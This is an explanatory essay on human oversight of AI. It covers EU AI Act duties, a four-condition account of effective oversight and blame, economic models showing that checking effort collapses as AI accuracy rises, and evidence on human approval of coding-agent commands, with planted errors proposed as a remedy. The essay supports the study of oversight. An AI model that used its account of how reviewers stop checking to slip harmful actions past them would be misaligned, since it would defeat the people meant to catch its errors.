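# Overseer motivation, blame and the moral crumple zone in human oversight of AI

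## What human oversight asks of a person

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by a person who can detect its errors and intervene. Legislators rely on it heavily. The researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found a push to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues report in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

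The overseer is the person who does this work, and often neither built the system nor decided to buy it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity and measures its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to score claims for signs of fraud. The system passes suspicious claims to an officer, who can confirm the flag, which suspends the payment, or clear it. The system is right nineteen times in twenty. A proper check takes half an hour of reading records and making phone calls, while confirming takes one click. The agency counts closed cases, and nobody re-examines a confirmed flag unless the claimant appeals. The officer therefore has little reason, apart from her own conscience,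 to check carefully.

Suppose one flag is wrong because the system matched the claimant to a stranger's bank account, and the officer couldn't have discovered the error because her screen doesn't show that data. The claimant misses a month's rent, and the decision is in the officer's name. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

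Punishing officers for the errors they let through is the obvious way to motivate them, but it makes the unfair blame worse unless the agency can tell which errors they could have caught.

### Provider, deployer and overseer in the AI Act

The Act divides the work of oversight between two parties, the provider and the deployer, and assigns the task itself to a person. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, a person or organisation, uses the system under its own authority in professional activity. In the example, a software company is the provider, the benefits agency is the deployer and the officer is the overseer. Overseers may be employees who use the system in their daily work or outsiders whom the deployer brings in, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at a 2025 expert seminar that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues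 document in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The article's text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the current Act.

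Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated output in place of checking for oneself;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
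- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The deployer's part is shorter. Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority that the task demands, and with the "necessary support". The Article does not define support. Under Article 26(3), deployers remain free to organise their own resources when they implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. These provisions therefore leave caseload, pay and performance targets largely to the agency.

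Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act places a duty on the overseer. The provider must enable her to oversee the system, and the deployer must choose and equip her. Her employment contract, professional rules and any other applicable law govern what she does with the system's flags.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products such as medical devices and toys. Its recitals say the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the stand-alone group includes systems for access to essential services, so a benefits tool would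 normally belong to it. An agency that already runs such a tool may have longer, because systems in use before the start date come under the new rules only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same regulation loosened Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Article 4 now requires them to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and expressly does not oblige them to guarantee any particular level. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 or 26(2).

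### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, offer a definition. They start from the purpose of reducing risk, which Article 14(2) also names, and derive four conditions that a person must meet to reduce it reliably.

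**Causal power** is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. The officer has it if clearing a flag stops the suspension. She lacks it if she has only what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as pressing a broken stop button or giving input that her workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as real. By that reasoning, an officer who could clear a flag but would annoy her manager by doing so has causal power, which may seem harsh on her.

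**Epistemic access** means that the overseer knows enough, when she decides, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. Her knowledge need not be perfect, but without enough of it, her power to intervene is of little use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents in a biology laboratory, points out that a pause button does not help users who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

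**Self-control** means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion or the job itself can undermine it. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of driverless vehicles as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off.

An overseer has **fitting intentions** if they intend to reduce risk while giving other legitimate interests their due. The extreme failure is sabotage, as in the paper's example of a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary failures look more like indifference or divided loyalty. A recruiter whose main job is to invite the strongest candidates may resist correcting an unfair ranking when that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

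Sterz and colleagues then observe that the conditions other than fitting intentions are the usual requirements for moral responsibility. A person is responsible for something if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about it and were in control of their own conduct. In symbols, with *C*, *K*, *S* and *F* standing for causal power, epistemic access (knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions:

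- Responsible = *C* and *K* and *S*
- Effective = *C* and *K* and *S* and *F*
- so Effective = Responsible and *F*

The paper's slogan is "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The plus sign means that both are required, so even strong good will does not make up for missing knowledge.

The formula separates the two problems in the benefits office. If the error was in bank data that the officer could not see, she lacked epistemic access. She was therefore neither effective nor morally responsible for the wrong suspension, and blaming her is unfair. The same holds if her override did nothing, or if she was too exhausted to use it. But if she had the claimant's file open, a working override and was alert, and she confirmed the flag because she could not be bothered to read, she lacked only fitting intentions. Blaming her is then fair, though her oversight failed just as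 badly as in the other cases.

A person who is responsible in this sense can be blamed, but may not deserve it. An officer who meets all four conditions and makes an honest misjudgement is also responsible, but few people would blame her as much as the officer who never read the file. Several parties can be responsible at once. If the agency knew about the faulty bank matching and could have fixed it, it is responsible even if the officer was careless. Sterz and colleagues add that their account is a moral one, and warn against applying it directly to law.

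Some evidence suggests that overseers see their position in roughly these terms. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. A manager or a court may judge overseers differently from how they see themselves.

The scheme defines epistemic access in terms of what the overseer knows. Read literally, this excuses an officer from blame if she never opened the file, because she did not know what was in it. The sensible fix is to ask what she would have known after a reasonable look. That makes her responsible again, but someone must then decide how much checking was reasonable with sixty flags in the queue.

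The border between self-control and intentions is also unclear. People who work with a reliable system for a long time, and suffer no bad consequences, can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues write that this could be a failure of self-control or a case of intentions that no longer fit the job, without choosing between them. The difference matters to the overseer because she is to blame if she stopped caring, but not if her attention lapsed as any normal person's would. An outsider who sees only a row of quickly confirmed flags often can't tell which happened.

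All four conditions also come in degrees, and the framework doesn't specify how much of each is enough. This seems to imply that blame should come in degrees too. Even so, the specialists at the 2025 seminar adopted the same four conditions.

### Whether the Act reaches the will to scrutinise

The conditions match the Act well, except for the last one. The table below largely follows Sterz and colleagues' comparison, but the entry linking the word "support" to self-control is not theirs and is a more speculative reading.

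| Condition | What the benefits officer needs | Nearest wording in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to clear a flag that really stops the suspension | Override and stop functions, Art. 14(4)(d) and (e); "authority", Art. 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the claim and of the system's weak spots | Understanding and interpretation, Art. 14(4)(a) and (c); "competence" and "training", Art. 26(2) |
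| Self-control | Attention, and freedom to act on her own judgement | Freedom to disregard the output, Art. 14(4)(d); awareness of automation bias, Art. 14(4)(b); perhaps "support", Art. 26(2) |
| Fitting intentions | The will to find the flags that are wrong | No direct equivalent |

Sterz and colleagues conclude that fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent in the legal text", because the Act regulates actions, not states of mind. They mention the Act's penalties as an indirect incentive, but those are for infringements by providers, deployers and other operators, not by the employee who oversees the system.

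Article 14(1) governs how a system is designed, not whether the people overseeing it are willing to scrutinise its output. Its word "effectively" could be read to rule out oversight by an indifferent person, which the four conditions imply is ineffective. But the article requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively, so a well-designed fraud tool complies even if every officer clicks "confirm" without reading. Article 26(2) offers a stronger basis, since the "support" it requires could include sensible caseloads and protection for officers who override the system. The wording doesn't compel that reading, though, and support is better at helping people who already want to check than at making others want to. The Act comes closest to requiring actual scrutiny in Article 14(5), under which at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification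 system before the deployer acts on it. That rule applies only to this technology, has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, and specifies how many people must check but not how carefully.

Article 14(4) comes closest to psychology in its reference to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. They consider the legal definition, a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, workable but scientifically simplified. Psychologists define the bias more specifically, as letting the machine's answer replace one's own search for information. Under the Act, the system must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency. That is a modest target, because the officer may know that she relies on the score and still have no reason to stop.

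Laux and Ruschemeier also find it odd that Article 14 gives the duty to the provider, since the bias appears at the deployer and psychological research traces it to motivation and organisation as well as design. The software company can put a warning on the officer's screen, but it cannot control her targets.

Other European texts go further than the Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets out conditions for effective oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). They include the operator's intentions and the ability to act independently "without fear of repercussions", according to a law firm's summary, Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* reports that Spain's data protection agency wants any assessment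 of human involvement to consider overseers' diligence as well as their qualifications. The paper would also add criteria for moral character. It is hard to see how an agency would test for that, and a test at hiring would not help much if the job then reduces the overseer's motivation.

Employers can probably influence motivation more than character. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Employers can also weaken motivation. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly over engaging with them critically. An agency could set its benefits officer such a target and still give her all the competence, training and authority that Article 26(2) requires.

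## Why checking stops paying when the AI is usually right

Even if an agency dropped its productivity targets and paid its officers for correct decisions, careful checking would still be hard to buy, and would get harder as its AI improved. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School set out the first version of this argument in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). As Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it, people who review outputs that are almost always correct do a lot of work to find few errors, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to a much wider range of pay schemes and call it incentive collapse.

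### A model of the overseer's effort

Yin and colleagues model an employer who hands out tasks and a worker who receives an AI answer with each one. Their running example is data labelling, but the structure fits the benefits officer too. It has four parts:

- *p* is the probability that the AI's answer is wrong. For the officer's fraud system, *p* = 0.05.
- *e* is the worker's effort, from 0 to 1. Zero means submitting the AI's answer unread. The employer cannot observe *e*.
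- *c*(*e*) is what that effort costs her in time and tedium. Each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.
- *q*(*e*) is the probability that she finds and corrects an error, if there is one. It rises with effort, with diminishing returns, and reaches 1 at full effort.

A wrong answer gets through only if the AI errs and the worker misses the error, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)), so the accuracy of the final output is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The worker knows *p*, the pay rule and how her effort affects detection, and she chooses the effort that maximizes her expected benefit from pay minus *c*(*e*).

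Suppose the employer pays a reward *R* for each correct output. A little more effort raises the chance of catching an error by *q*′(*e*), the slope of *q*, but this matters only in the fraction *p* of cases where there is an error to catch. The worker stops adding effort when the extra pay equals the extra cost:

*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

To hold the worker at a given effort, the employer must therefore double *R* whenever *p* halves. The employer also pays *R* on nearly every task, because the AI is nearly always right whether or not she checks. This is the reasoning behind Theorem 3.1 in the paper. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. Random spot checks do not lower the expected payment, because an employer who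 verifies a tenth of the cases and pays only on those needs a reward ten times as large.

For example, if *q*(*e*) = *e*, *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2 and the reward is 10 per correct output, the officer's best effort is 10*p*, up to the maximum of 1.

| AI error rate | Officer's best effort | Share of AI errors she catches | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | All | 0% |
| 5% | 0.5 | Half | 2.5% |
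| 1% | 0.1 | One in ten | 0.9% |

The 5 per cent system makes half as many errors as the 10 per cent system but produces worse results. With these numbers, it is the worst system the agency could buy, since *p*(1 − 10*p*) peaks at *p* = 0.05. Below that point, the AI's improvement outweighs the lost checking. Full effort reduces the officer's payoff by only 0.5 per case, a twentieth of the reward, but she still holds back because she gets the reward almost every time anyway. Keeping her effort at 0.5 with the 1 per cent system would take a reward of 50. These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and aren't estimates of any real workplace. The agency in the running example is worse off still, because it pays for closed cases and not for accuracy. In the model, this makes *R* = 0, so the officer's best effort is zero however often the system errs.

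Some decline in checking is sensible. If a wrong suspension does harm *H*, the effort that minimises the total of harm and the burden of checking is *Hp*, which also falls as errors become rarer. The problem is the gap between *H* and *R*, the officer's reward for each correct output. If *H* is 200, full effort is worthwhile until the AI errs less than once in 200 cases, but an officer whose *R* is 10 starts to reduce effort once the AI errs less than once in ten.

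Theorem 3.1 depends on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. A fine of *R* for each wrong output would give the officer the same reason to check as a reward of *R* for each correct one, and the employer's average costs would stay modest because errors are rare. But the fine would also have to grow as 1/*p*, and few employees could pay it.

### Can a cleverer pay rule help?

Yin and colleagues then consider any payment rule that depends only on which outputs were correct and on chance, and that never pays less for more correct answers. This covers bonuses for reaching a threshold, test questions with known answers and rewards for agreeing with other workers. They show in Theorem 3.2 that the expected payment still grows without limit as the AI's error rate, *p*, approaches zero. For a risk-neutral worker, it must be at least proportional to log(1/*p*). This lower bound grows far more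 slowly than 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, 1/*p* rises tenfold while log(1/*p*) only doubles.

This is because such a rule can respond to effort only through final accuracy, which effort can move only between 1 − *p* and 1. That range shrinks as the AI improves, but pay must still rise by a certain amount within it to reward care. A rule that works for systems with error rates of 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent needs a separate rise for each, so the total rise in pay grows without limit as the rule covers more accurate systems.

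This proof requires one pay rule that sustains effort at every possible *p*, but most employers don't need a rule that general. An employer who knows *p* can tailor the rule to it. In the illustration's 1 per cent system, for example, the agency could pay nothing for single cases and 82 for every batch of 100 without an error. The officer would then do best with an effort of about 0.5, and she would earn about 0.50 per case on average, compared with nearly 50 under the flat reward. As the AI improves, the batches have to get larger, but the average pay doesn't have to rise. Theorem 3.2 is therefore better read as a limit on pay rules fixed in advance than as proof that accuracy-based pay can never work.

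The batch bonus has practical problems, though. The agency would have to know the right answer in all 100 cases, which it cannot find out cheaply if it needs officers to catch the errors in the first place. It would also withhold the whole bonus over one error that the officer may have had no way to see. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the real outputs, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on *p*.

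If checking costs too much, employers may change the AI instead of what they pay people to check it. Bastani and Cachon's analysis implies that a rational manager might delay adopting a better system, do without human checks and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that an employer who wants effort from a person may invest less in the AI's reliability.

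A more attractive option is an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Wharton notes that oversight takes less effort when people can tell where the system is likely to fail. Suppose the system in the illustration errs in 5 per cent of cases overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the caseload, where it is wrong half the time. The officer puts full effort into checking those cases and does not check the rest. Her average effort drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the final error rate from 2.5 per cent to zero.

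All of this assumes that the overseer knows *p*. If an officer believes the system errs in 1 per cent of cases when it actually errs in 5 per cent, she will choose effort of 0.1, and 4.5 per cent of the final decisions will be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) studies such mistakes in a model where people divide limited effort among many projects. When people judge the AI correctly, a more capable AI raises total performance, because they put the effort they save into more projects. When they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total performance. When they underrate it, performance still improves, but more slowly. The benefits officer seems more likely to overrate the system than to underrate it, because she never hears about most of the errors she lets through, so the system looks better than it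 is.

### Delegating, verifying or doing the work by hand

The officer has to start from the system's flag, but many professionals can ignore the tool and do the task themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the worker choose how often to delegate a task to the AI and how hard to verify the result. If she detects an error, she redoes the task herself. Workers differ in how well they detect AI errors and in how cheaply they can do the task unaided. Each worker then ends up in one of three regimes:

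- Manual work, for people who do the task cheaply but are poor at detecting AI errors.
- Pure delegation, without any checking, for people who find the task costly and are poor at detecting errors.
- Verified delegation, for people who detect errors well enough to make checking worth their while.

The switches between regimes can be abrupt. In the basic model the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks she delegates, so she delegates everything or nothing, and a small change in her ability or in the AI can switch her from one to the other. This could explain why checking in an office might drop sharply soon after an upgrade rather than decline over months. The switch is abrupt partly because the payoff is linear. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster the more she delegates, the switch becomes gradual, but the broad pattern remains.

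With the paper's default numbers, a better AI can lead to a lower success rate. The AI succeeds at 65 per cent of tasks and the worker at 75 per cent, and success is worth 14 more to her than failure. Delegating without checking lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4, so she delegates if avoiding the work is worth more than that to her. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, this threshold falls to 0.7. A worker who cannot detect AI errors, and to whom avoiding the work is worth 1, used to do the task by hand and succeed 75 per cent of the time. She now delegates it and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. She is neither biased nor mistaken about the AI, but her employer, which has 26 at stake on each task, would rather she still did the work herself.

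Someone who gets modestly better at detecting errors can end up with worse results if she switches from doing a task manually to checking the AI's output before she can check well enough to match her earlier performance.

Huang and colleagues show how an institution could estimate these quantities from its records, using a dataset of clinicians' diagnoses. One clinician, working alone, matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. With the AI's output in view, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about two-thirds of the time. This looks like delegation with weak checking, though the drop from working alone is only two cases. They present the exercise as a demonstration of method, not a test of the theory.

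### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The closest experimental test is in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to screen 44 job applications for mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

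Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told those with AI roughly how accurate their system was. Everyone screened four applications unaided and eight more under their assigned condition, with feedback after each application. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The times and accuracy rates below are the average for the group without AI plus his regression estimates.

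| Condition | Stated accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| "Bad" AI | about 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| "Good" AI | about 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| "Perfect" AI | over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

As the effort model predicts, recruiters in the "bad" group, who had the less accurate AI, spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those in the "good" group. The difference is large and statistically clear. They did not click through significantly more of the applicants' information, which was Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

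The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap between the "good" and "bad" groups could easily be chance (p-value about 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were, the "bad" AI group scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time data but too strong for the claim that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions.

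The results from the group without AI also cast some doubt on the idea that a good AI makes people stop looking. Recruiters with a good AI spent only about a second less than recruiters with none, which is not a significant difference. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI still took 19 seconds per application and rejected about 15 per cent of the advice, nearly all of which was right, even though their best effort in the model is close to zero. The most noticeable result is that recruiters with a visibly poor AI worked harder than everyone else.

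The economist's worry about idle overseers may be misplaced for this task. Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the "good" AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time, about ten percentage points better than the recruiters who used it, whose overrides made the results worse. Yin and colleagues' model, in which effort can only correct errors, leaves out this harm. If *q*(*e*) came with a matching risk of false corrections, more effort could make the final output worse, and the risk would matter more as the AI improved. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. One group read that its tool had performed "very well" and the other read "well", so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time spent.

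Simple free-riding doesn't explain how radiologists use AI either. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet access to it did not improve their average performance. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and did not account for often looking at the same information as the AI.

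### How people approve AI agents' requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier company figure was 93 per cent, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

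A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped checking. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97 in 100 are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve those 97. The rise from 93 per cent might mean users became less careful or the agent made fewer harmful requests.

The share of dangerous requests that people stop is a more useful measure. In Anthropic's tests, as reported by the website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while an automated classifier caught 937 of them. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic released the data to explain why it was replacing most of these human approvals with automated ones, so it had some interest in showing manual review at its worst. Even so, a catch rate this low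 suggests that people were not reading the requests carefully.

The decline over a session has two possible explanations. One is that a user who starts out unsure of *p* may reasonably conclude, after dozens of harmless requests, that dangerous ones are very rare, and so check less. In the effort model, a user who already knows *p* has no reason to check less at the fiftieth request than at the first. The other explanation is what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The approval figures cannot distinguish between the two, and Sterz and colleagues left the same question open about learned carelessness.

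Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. That fits the idea that people save their effort for decisions they expect to disagree with, although a user may reject a plan because she wants something different.

OpenAI describes a similar pattern with its agent Codex, in which users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. The company attributes this to lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue or both. Neither is a problem of incentives. A higher reward for careful checking would not much help a user who cannot tell what a command does, unless it persuaded her to learn. Unlike the benefits officer, many of these users also have a direct stake in the outcome, since a destructive command may wreck their own work. Their approvals suggest that such a stake doesn't guarantee careful checking.

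### Pride, concern and lapses of attention

People check for reasons other than money, and the model can accommodate some of them. Suppose the officer values sparing a claimant a wrong suspension at *H*, and separately gets satisfaction *m* from each unit of effort she puts into checking, whether or not she finds anything. With the same cost and detection functions as before, her best effort becomes:

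*e* = (*R* + *H*)*p* + *m*

Concern for claimants, like pay, therefore motivates less checking as errors become rarer. If *R* is 10 and *H* is 40, the officer's effort is 0.5 when the system errs once in a hundred cases, but 0.25 when it errs once in two hundred. She cares just as much, but each check is half as likely to help anyone. Effort falls less when it comes mainly from professional pride. If *R* is still 10, *H* is zero and *m* is 0.4, her effort is 0.5 at the higher error rate and 0.45 at the lower one. On this reasoning, an agency that wants its officers to keep checking a very good AI should be concerned with whether they take pride in the checking itself.

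It is unclear whether that kind of pride is common among overseers. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans analyses jobs in which workers choose to spend unpaid time on tasks they enjoy, but overseers may not enjoy confirming flags that are nearly always right. Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Yin and colleagues' model has no term for norms, so it can't settle the question. The recruiters with the near-perfect AI kept reading applications for no obvious financial gain, which is weak evidence that something besides the bonus motivated them. They may also have distrusted what they had been told about the AI, or felt that they owed an hour's work for an hour's pay.

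The model fits lapses of attention less well, because nobody chooses them. Yin and colleagues assume that full effort catches every error. If an officer's best effort catches only 80 per cent, because she is tired or her attention drifts over a long run of correct flags, then a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will leave at least 1 per cent of decisions wrong, whatever the agency pays. She cannot catch the mistaken bank match however hard she tries. An agency that paid her by accuracy would dock her pay for that error just as it would for one she had not bothered to look for.

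## Planted errors, bonuses and job design

Pay for accuracy gives a worker little reason to check a good AI, because checking only matters when the AI errs, which is rare. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI answers in a random share *ρ* of tasks and pay the worker a bonus *b* for each one she corrects. The employer already knows the right answers to these tasks, so it can tell whether she has earned the bonus.

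### Why the AI's error rate drops out

The worker knows *ρ* and *b* but not which tasks carry a planted error, so she has to choose her effort before she finds out. Theorem 4.1 gives the point at which she stops adding effort:

*ρ* × *μ*(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *μ*(*b*) is the value she puts on the bonus, which is *b* if she is indifferent to risk. The condition has the same form as the one for a reward per correct output, but with *ρ* in place of *p*, because only planted errors earn the bonus. The AI's error rate *p* falls as the system improves, but the employer sets *ρ*.

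With the cost and detection functions used before, the officer's best effort is *ρb*. If the agency plants errors in 5 per cent of cases (*ρ* = 0.05) and pays 10 for each one she catches (*b* = 10), her effort is 0.5, whether the system itself errs once in twenty cases or once in a thousand. She catches half the planted errors, so the agency expects to pay 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per case in bonuses, plus the cost of preparing the errors. To get the same effort with the system that errs in 1 per cent of cases, the flat reward cost nearly 50 per case and the batch bonus about 0.50.

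Ordinary test questions with known answers don't achieve this, because the AI gets nearly all of them right too. Even with planted errors, less effort is worth paying for as the system improves and real errors become rarer, so the agency should lower the bonus over time.

The model also assumes that anyone who overturns the AI has found an error. But a fraud flag can only be upheld or cleared, so an officer who cleared every flag unread would catch every planted error. She would earn 0.50 per case, twice what honest checking brings her, while letting real fraud through. To prevent this, the agency would have to plant correct flags as well and withhold bonuses from officers who clear them.

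Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of data labelling. It cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 per cent with survey data and 70 per cent with protein data. The simulated workers chose their effort according to the model, so the savings are not evidence that real people would do the same.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When a security screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few fakes, and some airports reward or penalise staff on their scores.

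In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million fake threats and 728 screeners. The fakes appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags. The screeners searched the images themselves rather than overseeing an AI, so the study is more relevant to planted errors as a measuring tool than to incentive collapse.

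Screeners' scores on fakes predicted their performance on real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79 per cent of the items. A screener whose hit rate on fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of passing a covert test. But hit rates were higher on fakes than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90 per cent of fakes won't necessarily find 90 per cent of real weapons.

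Individual scores are also noisy. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person, which required an average of 214 fakes per screener in six months. In the last half-year, 82 per cent of screeners had seen too few to reach that standard. The benefits officer would need to check about 4,300 cases to see that many planted errors if 5 per cent of her cases contained one, which would take more than a year at half an hour per case. The number needed depends on how much officers differ, but an agency that disciplined officers on the basis of a few dozen planted errors would often punish them for bad luck.

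Fakes may also help screeners stay alert. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin reports an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained screeners found more threats when threats were common. The improvement carried over to a final set in which threats were rare again. If this holds for AI oversight, planted errors could reduce lapses of attention that extra pay does not prevent. But people may find more threats partly because they become more willing to report one, which would also produce more false alarms. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms.

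### Recognisable fakes and real claimants

A planted error motivates checking only if the overseer can't spot it without checking. Yin and colleagues show that partial recognition weakens the incentive without removing it. If the officer can sometimes recognise planted errors, and so puts the chance that a real flag is planted at 4 per cent instead of 5, her effort on real flags falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always recognise them, she checks only the planted cases, so she gets a perfect score but catches no real errors.

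Screeners can sometimes tell that a projected threat is fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats from their own airport. They judged that 34 per cent looked artificial in some specific way or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. To measure how much this affects detection, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, from the same research group, had 83 other screeners search the same images in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). Fakes that lay at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find, but removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Many fakes also appeared in uncluttered bags, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide a weapon, and this had a larger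 effect. Excluding those images lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors for AI oversight. The employer can alter the AI's answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. Or it can reuse old cases in which someone corrected a real AI error. These look authentic but include only errors that somebody noticed, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an overseer would catch errors like the mistaken bank match, which the officer cannot see on her screen.

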